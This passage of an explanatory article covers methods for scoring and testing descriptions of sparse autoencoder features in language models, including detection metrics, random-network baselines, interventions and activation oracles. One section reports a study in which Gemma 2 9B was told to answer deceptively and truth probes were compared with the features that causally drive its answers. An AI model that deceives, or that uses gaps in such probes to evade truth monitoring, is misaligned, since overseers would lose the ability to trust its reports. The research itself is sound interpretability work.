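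Yes-or-no questions don't measure how strongly a feature responds. For example, detection counts the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak response to other landmarks the same as its strong response to the bridge. Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions drafted only from passages with the strongest activations were often too narrow, while those drafted from passages across the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative.

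### Paris or France?

Researchers turn the scorer's hits and misses into a number, and the formula they choose can determine which description scores best. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. The description "Paris" fits 40 passages, and the feature fires on all of them. The description "France" fits 200, and the feature fires on 90 of them.

Precision is how often the feature fires on passages that fit the description. It is 100% (40/40) for "Paris" and 45% (90/200) for "France". Recall is how often the description fits passages that activate the feature. It is 40% (40/100) for "Paris" and 90% (90/100) for "France". The low recall of "Paris" shows that it is too narrow, and the low precision of "France" shows that it is too broad.

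Researchers often want a single number. The F1 score combines precision and recall in a way that punishes a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive passages that the description leaves out. "Paris" leaves out all 9,900 inactive passages, so its balanced accuracy is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%. "France" covers 110 of them and leaves out the other 9,790, or 98.9%, so its balanced accuracy is (90% + 98.9%)/2, or about 94%.

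| Metric | "Paris" | "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 45% |
| Recall | 40% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 94% |

"France" has excellent balanced accuracy, even though the feature is inactive on most passages about France. The 110 mistakes barely lower the score because they are a tiny fraction of 9,900. Both descriptions have mediocre and nearly equal F1 scores.

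F1 can also mislead if the test sample is unrepresentative. Suppose researchers test "France" on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that do not. It will correctly cover about 45 of the active passages and, on average, wrongly cover fewer than one of the inactive ones. Its precision now appears to be about 99% and its F1 about 0.94, while the F1 of "Paris" stays at 0.57. A detection test with random inactive passages therefore shows when a description is too narrow but often fails to show when one is too broad.

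The remedy is to include hard negatives, passages that fit the description but do not activate the feature, such as articles about Lyon or French wine. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade correct predictions on unseen passages as moderate support for a description. They give the top grade only when the tests include hard negatives and counterexamples and the description also distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

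### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put 19 earlier evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and tested 18 metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They started with units and concepts that matched well, and with labels marking which inputs contained each concept. In the missing-labels check, they erased a random half of these labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the extra-labels check, they doubled the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, to imitate a description that is too broad. Either change makes the match worse, so a sound metric should give a lower score.

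They ran the checks on vision and language models and counted how often each metric fell by more than a thousandth of its range.

| Metric | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% |

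Only F1, correlation and three other metrics passed. AUC, which many detection and fuzzing studies report, is the chance that the scorer rates a random active passage above a random inactive one. Like balanced accuracy, it failed because most features rarely fire. Suppose a feature fires on 10 passages in 10,000, and a perfect description is changed so that it also matches 10 other passages. Its precision drops from 100% to 50%, but its balanced accuracy only to 99.95%.

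The last row uses the mix of top and random inputs that is common in simulation scoring. The metric passed on a representative sample but failed on this one. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why some of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons had high simulation scores but did badly on the stricter test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

The checks are meant as a minimum requirement, and a metric that passes them may still not show which of two flawed descriptions is better. In the Paris example, both descriptions have a correlation of 0.63.

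### Finding the intruder

A description may score low because it is poor or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without using descriptions. They showed a judge five short passages with some tokens highlighted. Four activated the feature at similar strengths, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. The judge had to find the intruder, and guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

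The human judges, who were the researchers, found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features from a small language model. Their accuracy rose to 78% when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of the activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in a similar order (a correlation of 0.85), so a language model can do most of the judging.

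An intruder test does not use a description, so it cannot show that one is too broad or too narrow. Judges can also pass it with only a rough idea of what the feature responds to. If four passages are about Paris and the intruder is about plumbing, a judge who thinks "France" will do as well as one who thinks "Paris". The test is most useful alongside detection. If people can find the intruder but the description scores badly on detection, the description is probably the problem.

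Paulo and Belrose also tried a version in which all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. If features were simply on or off and had one meaning, the odd passage should be impossible to identify. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a passage from the weakest tenth among four from the strongest tenth 51% of the time, but did no better than chance at picking out a strong passage among four weak ones. So for many features, weakly activating passages differ noticeably from strongly activating ones, and a description can do well on yes-or-no questions without mentioning the difference.

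### Does the feature fire on similar text?

The activating examples for a feature labeled "harmful requests" cannot show that it fires on harmful requests in general, because they include none of the requests on which it didn't fire. People who read the label tend to assume that it does. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this assumption by giving GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating passages for each feature and asking for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

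In the Paris example, this corresponds to precision. If sensitivity is low, the description is too broad, even if it fits the examples perfectly. The test does not detect descriptions that are too narrow, because the new texts resemble examples the researchers already have, and the feature may also fire on something quite different.

Most features did well, but of 1,347 features in a large SAE whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Human annotators then compared texts with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. So poor imitations did not cause most of the failures.

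Tian and colleagues left out very rare features and those that stopped firing when the passages were shortened, so these figures cover only about a fifth of the features they sampled. In preliminary trials, adding a machine-written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They think the descriptions were too general, which is the error that detection tends to miss.

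Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested features on paraphrases instead of new texts. They studied TopK SAEs, which score every dictionary entry for each token and keep only the k highest. As they enlarged the dictionary and raised k together, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while common features remained much more stable. Raising k alone from 32 to 128 lowered that share from 0.645 to 0.497, whereas quadrupling the dictionary alone made almost no difference.

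One explanation is that rare features often only just make the top k, so a small change in wording lets another feature overtake them. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared after 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest from it after 0.6%. If this is right, a feature may fail to activate because of the SAE's cutoff, and the network may still carry the information.

The two studies disagree about what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries (0.85 to 0.87 with a million entries, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000) and higher when more features were active at once. They used different models and texts and did not single out rare features, so it is too early to generalise from either result.

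What a paraphrase test shows depends on the description being tested. A feature that represents the word "Paris" should stop firing when "Paris" is replaced with "the French capital", but the same result would be evidence against the label "the city of Paris".

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Some of these models had not yet been trained. In others, the researchers had replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token, with new noise every time a token appeared. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each SAE and to run the detection and fuzzing tests.

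In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained networks' advantage was clearer in the smallest models.

The networks were untrained, but the SAEs were trained and found real patterns. One feature in an untrained network fires on "papers", and its description correctly mentions that word. Heap and colleagues leave the cause open, but one plausible explanation is that random layers transform each word consistently, so the word can still be identified. Features in the random networks did tend to fire on only one or a few different tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still matched their descriptions.

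A high score therefore does not show that a network has learned to represent what the label names. On theories that base content on training, the "papers" feature in an untrained network has no content, even though its description is accurate about when it fires. This is less of a worry for a label that covers many different words, such as "transit infrastructure", than for one that could be describing a single word. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not reveal whether SAEs find anything extra in trained networks.

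Randomising the SAE instead of the network leads to a similar conclusion. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the directions or the activation patterns of SAEs at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This fits what Shi and colleagues found with directions that had barely moved.

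Some metrics avoid this weakness. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested image SAEs on photographs with annotated contents. Scores on several metrics dropped sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and one fell almost to zero. But this approach needs annotations for the relevant concepts, which researchers rarely have for a language model's features.

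### Scores without descriptions

A scorer could also do well by exploiting how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. Chen reconstructed the marks on each passage and found that inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average, while active ones had 1.9. A scorer could therefore answer "no" whenever a passage had the number of marks that the program gave to inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. This rule achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the descriptions, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read them.

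The rule had an advantage because it used the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. A small set of runs on a Gemma model was inconclusive.

The language models did not necessarily use this rule. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the score of a Llama model that had done many of the original runs hardly changed. The other original scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have relied partly on position, because it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an active passage if the central token was unmarked.

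Swapping descriptions between features is a more direct check. In a simulation test on freshly selected text, a commercial model called Jev achieved a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so this model's score did depend on what the descriptions said. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong, but a score of 0.84 means little without the score of a rule that ignores the description.

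Comparing scores from different studies is also risky because the studies may use different settings for labelling and scoring. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that these settings affected scores more than the design of the SAE did, and that fuzzing was the least stable test.

### One description for many features

A description that fits its own feature well can also fit many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features from two language models that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features across 18 layers.

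McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The label provides 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

Detection does not measure this, because its score depends only on one description and one feature's activations. If two features fire on the same passages, the same description gets the same score for both. McCann therefore proposes discrimination scoring. For a feature f and a similar feature g, a scorer reads the description of f, one passage on which only f fires, and one on which only g fires. The scorer should judge f more likely to fire on the first passage. The description "plural nouns" would score about 50% if it fitted both features equally well. McCann has not yet run the test, which would take roughly 32 times as many queries as detection.

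Different features can correctly share a label if they represent the same property. More than half of the reused labels appeared in more than one layer, and a network might represent the same property again at a later stage of processing. In other cases, the label clearly leaves something out. The experts noted that some "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or scientific contexts, and that one responds to several languages. A claim that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" therefore needs to specify which feature it means.

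Machine-written labels may be vaguer still. *SAEExplainer* (2026) compared the similarity of 2,000 features' directions with the similarity of their descriptions. In the paper's examples, Neuronpedia's descriptions tended to be broad even for features that pointed in very different directions.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Researchers cannot tell from a bad score alone whether to rewrite the description or retrain the SAE. To find out, Kim and colleagues had their three experts diagnose features in stages. The experts first compared features with similar directions to look for pairs that divided a concept arbitrarily, such as the "sta" and "state" features. They then checked whether the remaining descriptions matched the activating passages. When a description did not match, the experts decided whether the labelling models had missed a pattern or there was none.

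In the final totals, arbitrary splits accounted for only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features. Another 5 to 9% had a pattern that their descriptions missed. Far more features had no coherent pattern, so better prompts for the labelling model would fix only a small part of the problem.

The study also tested relying on scores and other automatic measures alone. In a reference set of 233 features, this method recognised only 10% of those without a coherent pattern and classed 58% of them as well explained. Individual experts, with the help of their classifiers, recognised 67 to 87% of the features without a coherent pattern, but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the automatic method. The results support review by a group more strongly than review by one expert. On a measure that gives every category equal weight, each expert scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely above the automatic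 method's 0.36, while the three together scored 0.62.

Some features with no apparent pattern may have one that the passages do not reveal. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it are hard to summarise. Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need a separate category.

### What a high score establishes

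A high score shows that the description accurately predicts when the feature fires on the inputs tested. This is useful to someone who wants to find conversations about Paris, provided that the test included enough passages about other cities, such as Lyon, to check that the feature does not fire on those too. The score does not show whether the feature represents Paris itself or contexts in which the word "Paris" occurs.

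All these metrics also count every mismatch as an error in the description, though the network could have made the mistake. For the frog's cell, "small dark moving thing" would score higher than "food", so choosing the highest-scoring description would settle a philosophical question against Millikan's theory without any argument. A researcher who wants to allow for misrepresentation needs evidence besides the score, such as what the rest of the network does when the feature fires.

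## Testing a description by changing the feature

To show that a description meets the use criterion, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the network's output changes as the description implies. Tests on inputs alone are not enough.

### Removal, replacement and amplification

To change an SAE feature with activation f and direction d, researchers choose a new activation, f′, and add the difference to the network's own list of activations, h:

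h′ = h + (f′ − f)d

The remaining layers then run on h′. Suppose the feature's activation is 3 on the current token and never exceeds 10 on ordinary text.

1. Removal sets the activation to zero, so researchers subtract 3d. If the output gets worse in the way the label predicts, the network was relying on the feature.
2. Replacement gives the feature the activation it has on a different input. If that is 7, researchers add 4d. The output should move towards the answer that the other input would have produced. This is also called an interchange intervention or activation patching.
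3. Amplification sets the activation to a high value, often well above the normal maximum. At ten times the maximum, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers add 97d. This tests what the feature can make the network do.

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this formula keeps the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If researchers instead replace h with the SAE's reconstruction, they delete that part, and this alone may change the output.

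A removal test can miss a feature that the network uses, because other features may carry the same information. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Removing a feature that responded to a particular name weakened the model's preference for that name. But the model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed fifteen such features at once.

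### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known replacement experiment is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

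"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. This is a second network that imitates part of the original model's computation using 30 million features. The paper labelled the relevant features from the texts that activate them and sorted them into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". It fixed the labels before measuring the effects of any intervention, so the labels could not be adjusted to fit the results.

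They then suppressed one group at a time, pushing its activations below zero:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas".
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

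For the replacement, they ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. They went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group. The model answered "Sacramento". Features for places that are not US states could also change the answer, but had to be activated more strongly.

### Which descriptions of the Texas features survive

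These experiments show that the Texas features influence the answer. They also count against labeling them "say Austin", because suppressing "capital" made the model less likely to say Austin while the Texas features stayed active.

The swap alone would not have ruled out the label "say Sacramento", because activating a group that only made the model say "Sacramento" would have produced the same answer. To separate the two descriptions more directly, researchers could activate the California group while the model names the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the group represents California, and "Sacramento" if the group only makes it say that word.

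Several descriptions fit all the results. The features could represent the state of Texas, the word "Texas" or text about Texas, since a network that only linked the words "Texas" and "Austin" would respond to these changes in the same way. The label also applies to a group of features, some of which may represent something narrower, such as Texan politics. The results also don't show that the model always reasons in two steps. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas.

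Another complication is that the features belong to the transcoder, not to Claude. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) note that researchers judge a transcoder by whether its outputs match the original's, and two quite different mechanisms could produce the same outputs. But Claude itself answered "Sacramento", and the predicted change would probably not have appeared if the transcoder had badly misrepresented Claude's computation. Šekrst and Geld conclude that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

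A change's effects on other features are weaker evidence than its effect on the model's output. The method holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, so activations in those layers are guaranteed to agree with the predicted direct effects. In later layers, some of the predicted chains of influence may not exist in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's output. They also say their diagrams gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

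### Testing GPT-4's labels in both ways

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) compared prediction and intervention as tests of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. For the prediction test, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the phrases on which they fired fitted the explanations. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday, but not in one about Thursday.

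The interventions used tasks that depend on the concept in the label. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with one neuron's activation replaced by its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer "2001". Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, choosing a verb's tense and naming capitals.

The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect, so they changed many neurons at once. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words in the test sentences worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

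GPT-2 therefore did use information about these concepts, but GPT-4's labels were a poor way to locate it. The comparison slightly favours the correlation method because that method had access to the test sentences. The failure of single neurons is also weak evidence about SAE features.

### Describing a feature by its effects

If labels based on a feature's inputs predict its effects badly, researchers can base them on the effects instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways of doing this.

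The cheaper method, VocabProj, uses the matrix W that turns the network's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is the network's usual rescaling step, and d is the feature's direction. A language model then writes a description from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. Scoring the tokens takes one multiplication and no test inputs, but the method treats the direction as if it went straight to the output. It therefore works less well in early layers, where many later steps can change the feature's effect.

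To measure a feature's effect with TokenChange, researchers run 32 short, random passages through the model, first normally and then with the feature fixed at a high activation. They average the change in each token's score and give the language model the tokens whose scores changed most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated while the researchers amplified the feature and the other two while they amplified different features. The judge had to choose the set that matched the description, which random guessing would get right a third of the time.

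On one group of features from Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with input-based descriptions, 57% with VocabProj and 55% with TokenChange. Input-based descriptions usually did better on the input test, though. Combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10% on both tests for Gemma. The input test is lenient, so the description "France" would easily pass even if the feature fires only on Paris.

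Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that were never active in a large text sample and wrote prompts using the words those features promoted. The prompts activated 62% of such features in one kind of SAE and 9% in another. Output-based methods are less useful for features that no word expresses, such as one that tracks a token's position in a sentence.

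### When causes and effects call for different words

One feature in the study fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. A description based on only one of these observations would be misleading. Together they suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Such mismatches are common. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input-based and output-based (VocabProj) descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output-based description was more general, and for another 23%, each description covered a different part of what the feature did. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

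Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how closely the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its direction promotes, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature makes the promoted tokens more likely. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and features in late layers tended to have high output scores, but few features scored high on both. Selecting features by output score made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

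Knowing what activates a feature can help explain its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues studied an early-layer feature that fires on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label "school" would describe this output but leave out why the model produced it.

A researcher can label the war feature by its cause ("business rivalry"), its effect ("promotes the word 'war'") or both. The philosophers' theories suggest the following labels for it in a pretrained model, although the philosophers do not discuss this feature themselves.

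| Theory | Suggested label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information criterion | Business rivalry | The feature correlates with it |
| Neander | Business rivalry | Training favoured the earlier layers for responding to it |
| Millikan | "War" is about to appear | Raising the score for "war" helps only when this is true |
| Shea | "War" is likely to appear next | This correlation directly explains successful prediction |
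| Inferential role | Both cause and effect | Content depends on what leads to a state and what follows from it |
| Deployment functions | Depends on the product | A news classifier and a phone keyboard use the feature differently |

None of these theories supports describing a feature by its effect alone. On Millikan's theory, a beaver's tail slap represents danger, not the diving it causes. Similarly, promoting "war" is an effect of the feature, and the feature's content is whatever makes that effect appropriate. The label "promotes the word 'war'" describes only the effect, which is fine for steering but leaves open what the feature represents.

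A published list of features should give both what activates each feature and what the feature promotes, as in "fires on business rivalry; promotes 'war'". This records what researchers have measured and lets readers apply their own theory of what the feature represents.

### Predicting, steering and judging sentiment

A feature that fires on enthusiastic film reviews might be labelled "positive sentiment", but that label can mean several different things about the feature's effects. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish a feature that predicts sentiment, one that can be used for steering, and one that mediates the model's own judgement of sentiment.

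- To test prediction, researchers train a classifier on the feature's activations and try it on new reviews. As with any probe, success shows only that the information is available.
- To test steering, they amplify the feature while the model writes. The text may become more cheerful because the feature promotes words like "wonderful", even if it plays no part in how the model reads a review.
- To test mediation, they ask the model whether a review is positive and replace the feature's activation with the one it has on a negative review. The answer should change to "negative", while answers about the film's length or director should stay the same.

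A real review contains many clues, so it is hard to know which features should matter. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore uses pairs of sentences that differ in one known way, such as the deletion of the only emotional word. Before testing any features, the study checks that the model's answer shifts in the expected direction between the two sentences. Without that shift, a failed intervention provides no information about the feature.

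The features that predict truth can differ greatly from those that mediate a model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer questions deceptively and used a probe to detect truth in its activations. They ranked features once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists.

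Removing the shared features changed the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. In a closer check, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The shared features affect whether the model says "True", but they may just bias it towards one answer rather than represent whether a statement is true.

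### How well activations predict effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why more data on when features fire may not help. In their simplest example, two activations are equal on every ordinary input, but the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first will predict the output perfectly, yet changing the first does not affect the output. Testing more ordinary inputs cannot reveal which activation the output depends on, because the two are equal on all of them.

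Researchers can estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in each feature by running a single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, these estimates correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of cases where removal had an effect, compared with 17 to 35% for probes. The probes scored so low partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes read only the last token, and many of the features fired only on earlier ones.

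In one example, the model was completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

Other studies found similar results. Munigety found that the most selective name features tended to have the weakest effects (a correlation of −0.56), though this was in one small, old model. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features fired as before, but their effects shrank. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) asked AI agents to find features for given concepts. Several agents found features that separated the test texts almost perfectly, but few of these features steered the model reliably.

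What activates a feature sometimes matches the feature's effect on the model's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to add stop signs or pedestrians, or to turn green lights red. Among the features that responded most to these edits, those with stronger responses generally caused more braking when amplified. A driving model may be an easier case, since it has few possible actions and a pedestrian ahead is obviously relevant to them. The same may not hold for a language model's features, so it needs to be tested there.

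### Amplification beyond the normal range

Amplifying a feature often puts the network in a state that no ordinary input would cause, though it produces the most striking demonstrations. Guo and colleagues' estimates remained fairly accurate when they steered a feature by an amount based on its normal maximum, but were badly wrong for most features at five times that amount. A feature's effect at an extreme setting can therefore be a poor guide to its usual role.

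In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested a feature in a small Qwen model at several strengths. The feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it fired on phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The model normally included a disclaimer in 88% of its answers to questions about itself. Amplifying the feature should have raised this rate, but the rate fell to 34% and then to zero. At the moderate strength, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation.

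The model was also starting to break down. Only 12 of the 96 contemplative answers were free of obvious repetition, although the usual automatic check had flagged none of them. A feature in Gemma with a similar label gave a clearer result. Turning it down reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected from the label, but it also made the model speak as "we" in every answer, and the text remained fluent. Perhaps both features relate to how the model talks about itself, and disclaimers are only the most common form of this. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch of this kind, so the problem may be rare.

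Any large change can disrupt a network, so researchers also need to compare the effects of changing the feature with those of changing random directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features that the Qwen model could do without individually. When they suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 responses, including a recipe for "TOMOATO SOUP", had gaps or meaningless codes in place of content. Random changes that distorted the activations by a similar amount had this effect in only 6 of 2,400 responses.

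### Effects by an unused route

Even a modest change can produce the right answer by a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a small network. In a version with simple numbers, three units receive an input x. The first copies x but has no connection to the output. The second is always zero, although the output would respond to it. The third copies x and normally determines the output:

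output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

When x is 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x is 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose researchers study a direction that mixes the first two units equally. They run the network on x = 1 but replace the units' position along this direction with the position from x = 5. This raises the first two units by 2 each, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

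The change carried information from a unit with no influence into one that is normally silent, without using the real route through the third unit. The experiment therefore misleadingly suggests that the network stores x along this direction and uses it.

This can happen in language models too. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the 2023 study found that changing one layer's activations along a particular direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Replacing that layer's entire output had a small opposite effect (−8%), which suggests that the layer did not normally produce this preference. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

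Researchers can check for the problem by removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on a route the network doesn't normally use. They can also measure how much the remaining part varies on ordinary inputs, since a part that hardly varies is unlikely to carry information.

### Causal abstraction

To say that a network "uses" a feature for the state in its answer is still vague about how closely the network must match the description. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this precise. They compare the network, L, with a simpler algorithm, H. One rule, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if,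 for every change i in a specified set,

τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm.

One of their examples takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then returns 1 if those answers match and 0 if they do not. For the first pair, the network has one unit that computes x₁ − x₂ and another that computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Both units are zero when the inputs are equal, so matching activations translate to "equal" and different ones to "unequal".

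On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs are equal and the result is 1. We then give the first two units the activations they have on (1, 0, 0, 0), which are 1 and 0. This corresponds to changing the algorithm's first answer to "unequal", so the result should be 0, and the network's output does translate to 0. The description "whether the first two inputs are equal" fits the two units together but not either alone, because each responds to only one kind of inequality.

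For the Dallas question, the algorithm would find the city's state and then the state's capital. Replacing Texas with California changes the algorithm's answer to "Sacramento", and it changed Claude's answer the same way. That is only one swap, and the full claim covers every city and state in the specified set. Researchers can report the share of swaps that give the expected answer, as the 2023 study of GPT-2 did.

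The definition depends heavily on which translations it allows. If it allows any translation, however complicated, almost any system can count as running almost any algorithm. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules for translation would also lead researchers to find too many representations. They relate a state's content to its causes and effects within the algorithm, which supports including both causes and effects in a feature's label.

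Even when an algorithm matches a network perfectly, more than one description of the network's features can fit. An algorithm that looks up a state's capital has the same structure as one that looks up the city name paired with a state's name, such as "Texas". Every swap gives the same result in both, so causal abstraction cannot determine whether the features represent states or their names.

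## Descriptions produced directly from activations

The methods described so far divide a network's activity into units, such as neurons or SAE features, and then look for words that fit each unit. Researchers can also train a language model to describe a whole activation in sentences. They then don't have to study activating passages, and a sentence can express things that a short label cannot, for example that a user writes in English but seems to be a native speaker of Russian. But the language model can also write fluent sentences about things the activation does not contain.

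### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the design in 2024, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues extended it in 2025. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, describe how it works. The model under study, called the target, processes a prompt, and researchers record its activations at one layer for the last ten tokens. The oracle, usually the same model with a small set of extra weights, then receives a prompt that contains ten placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, a program adds the target's activation, h, to the oracle's own activation, r:

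r′ = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the program keeps only the direction of the target's activation and gives it the same length as r. The oracle then writes its answer.

The oracle trains on about a million examples with known answers. In these, it answers questions about instructions that the target received earlier, answers yes-or-no questions, or predicts the text around the recorded tokens.

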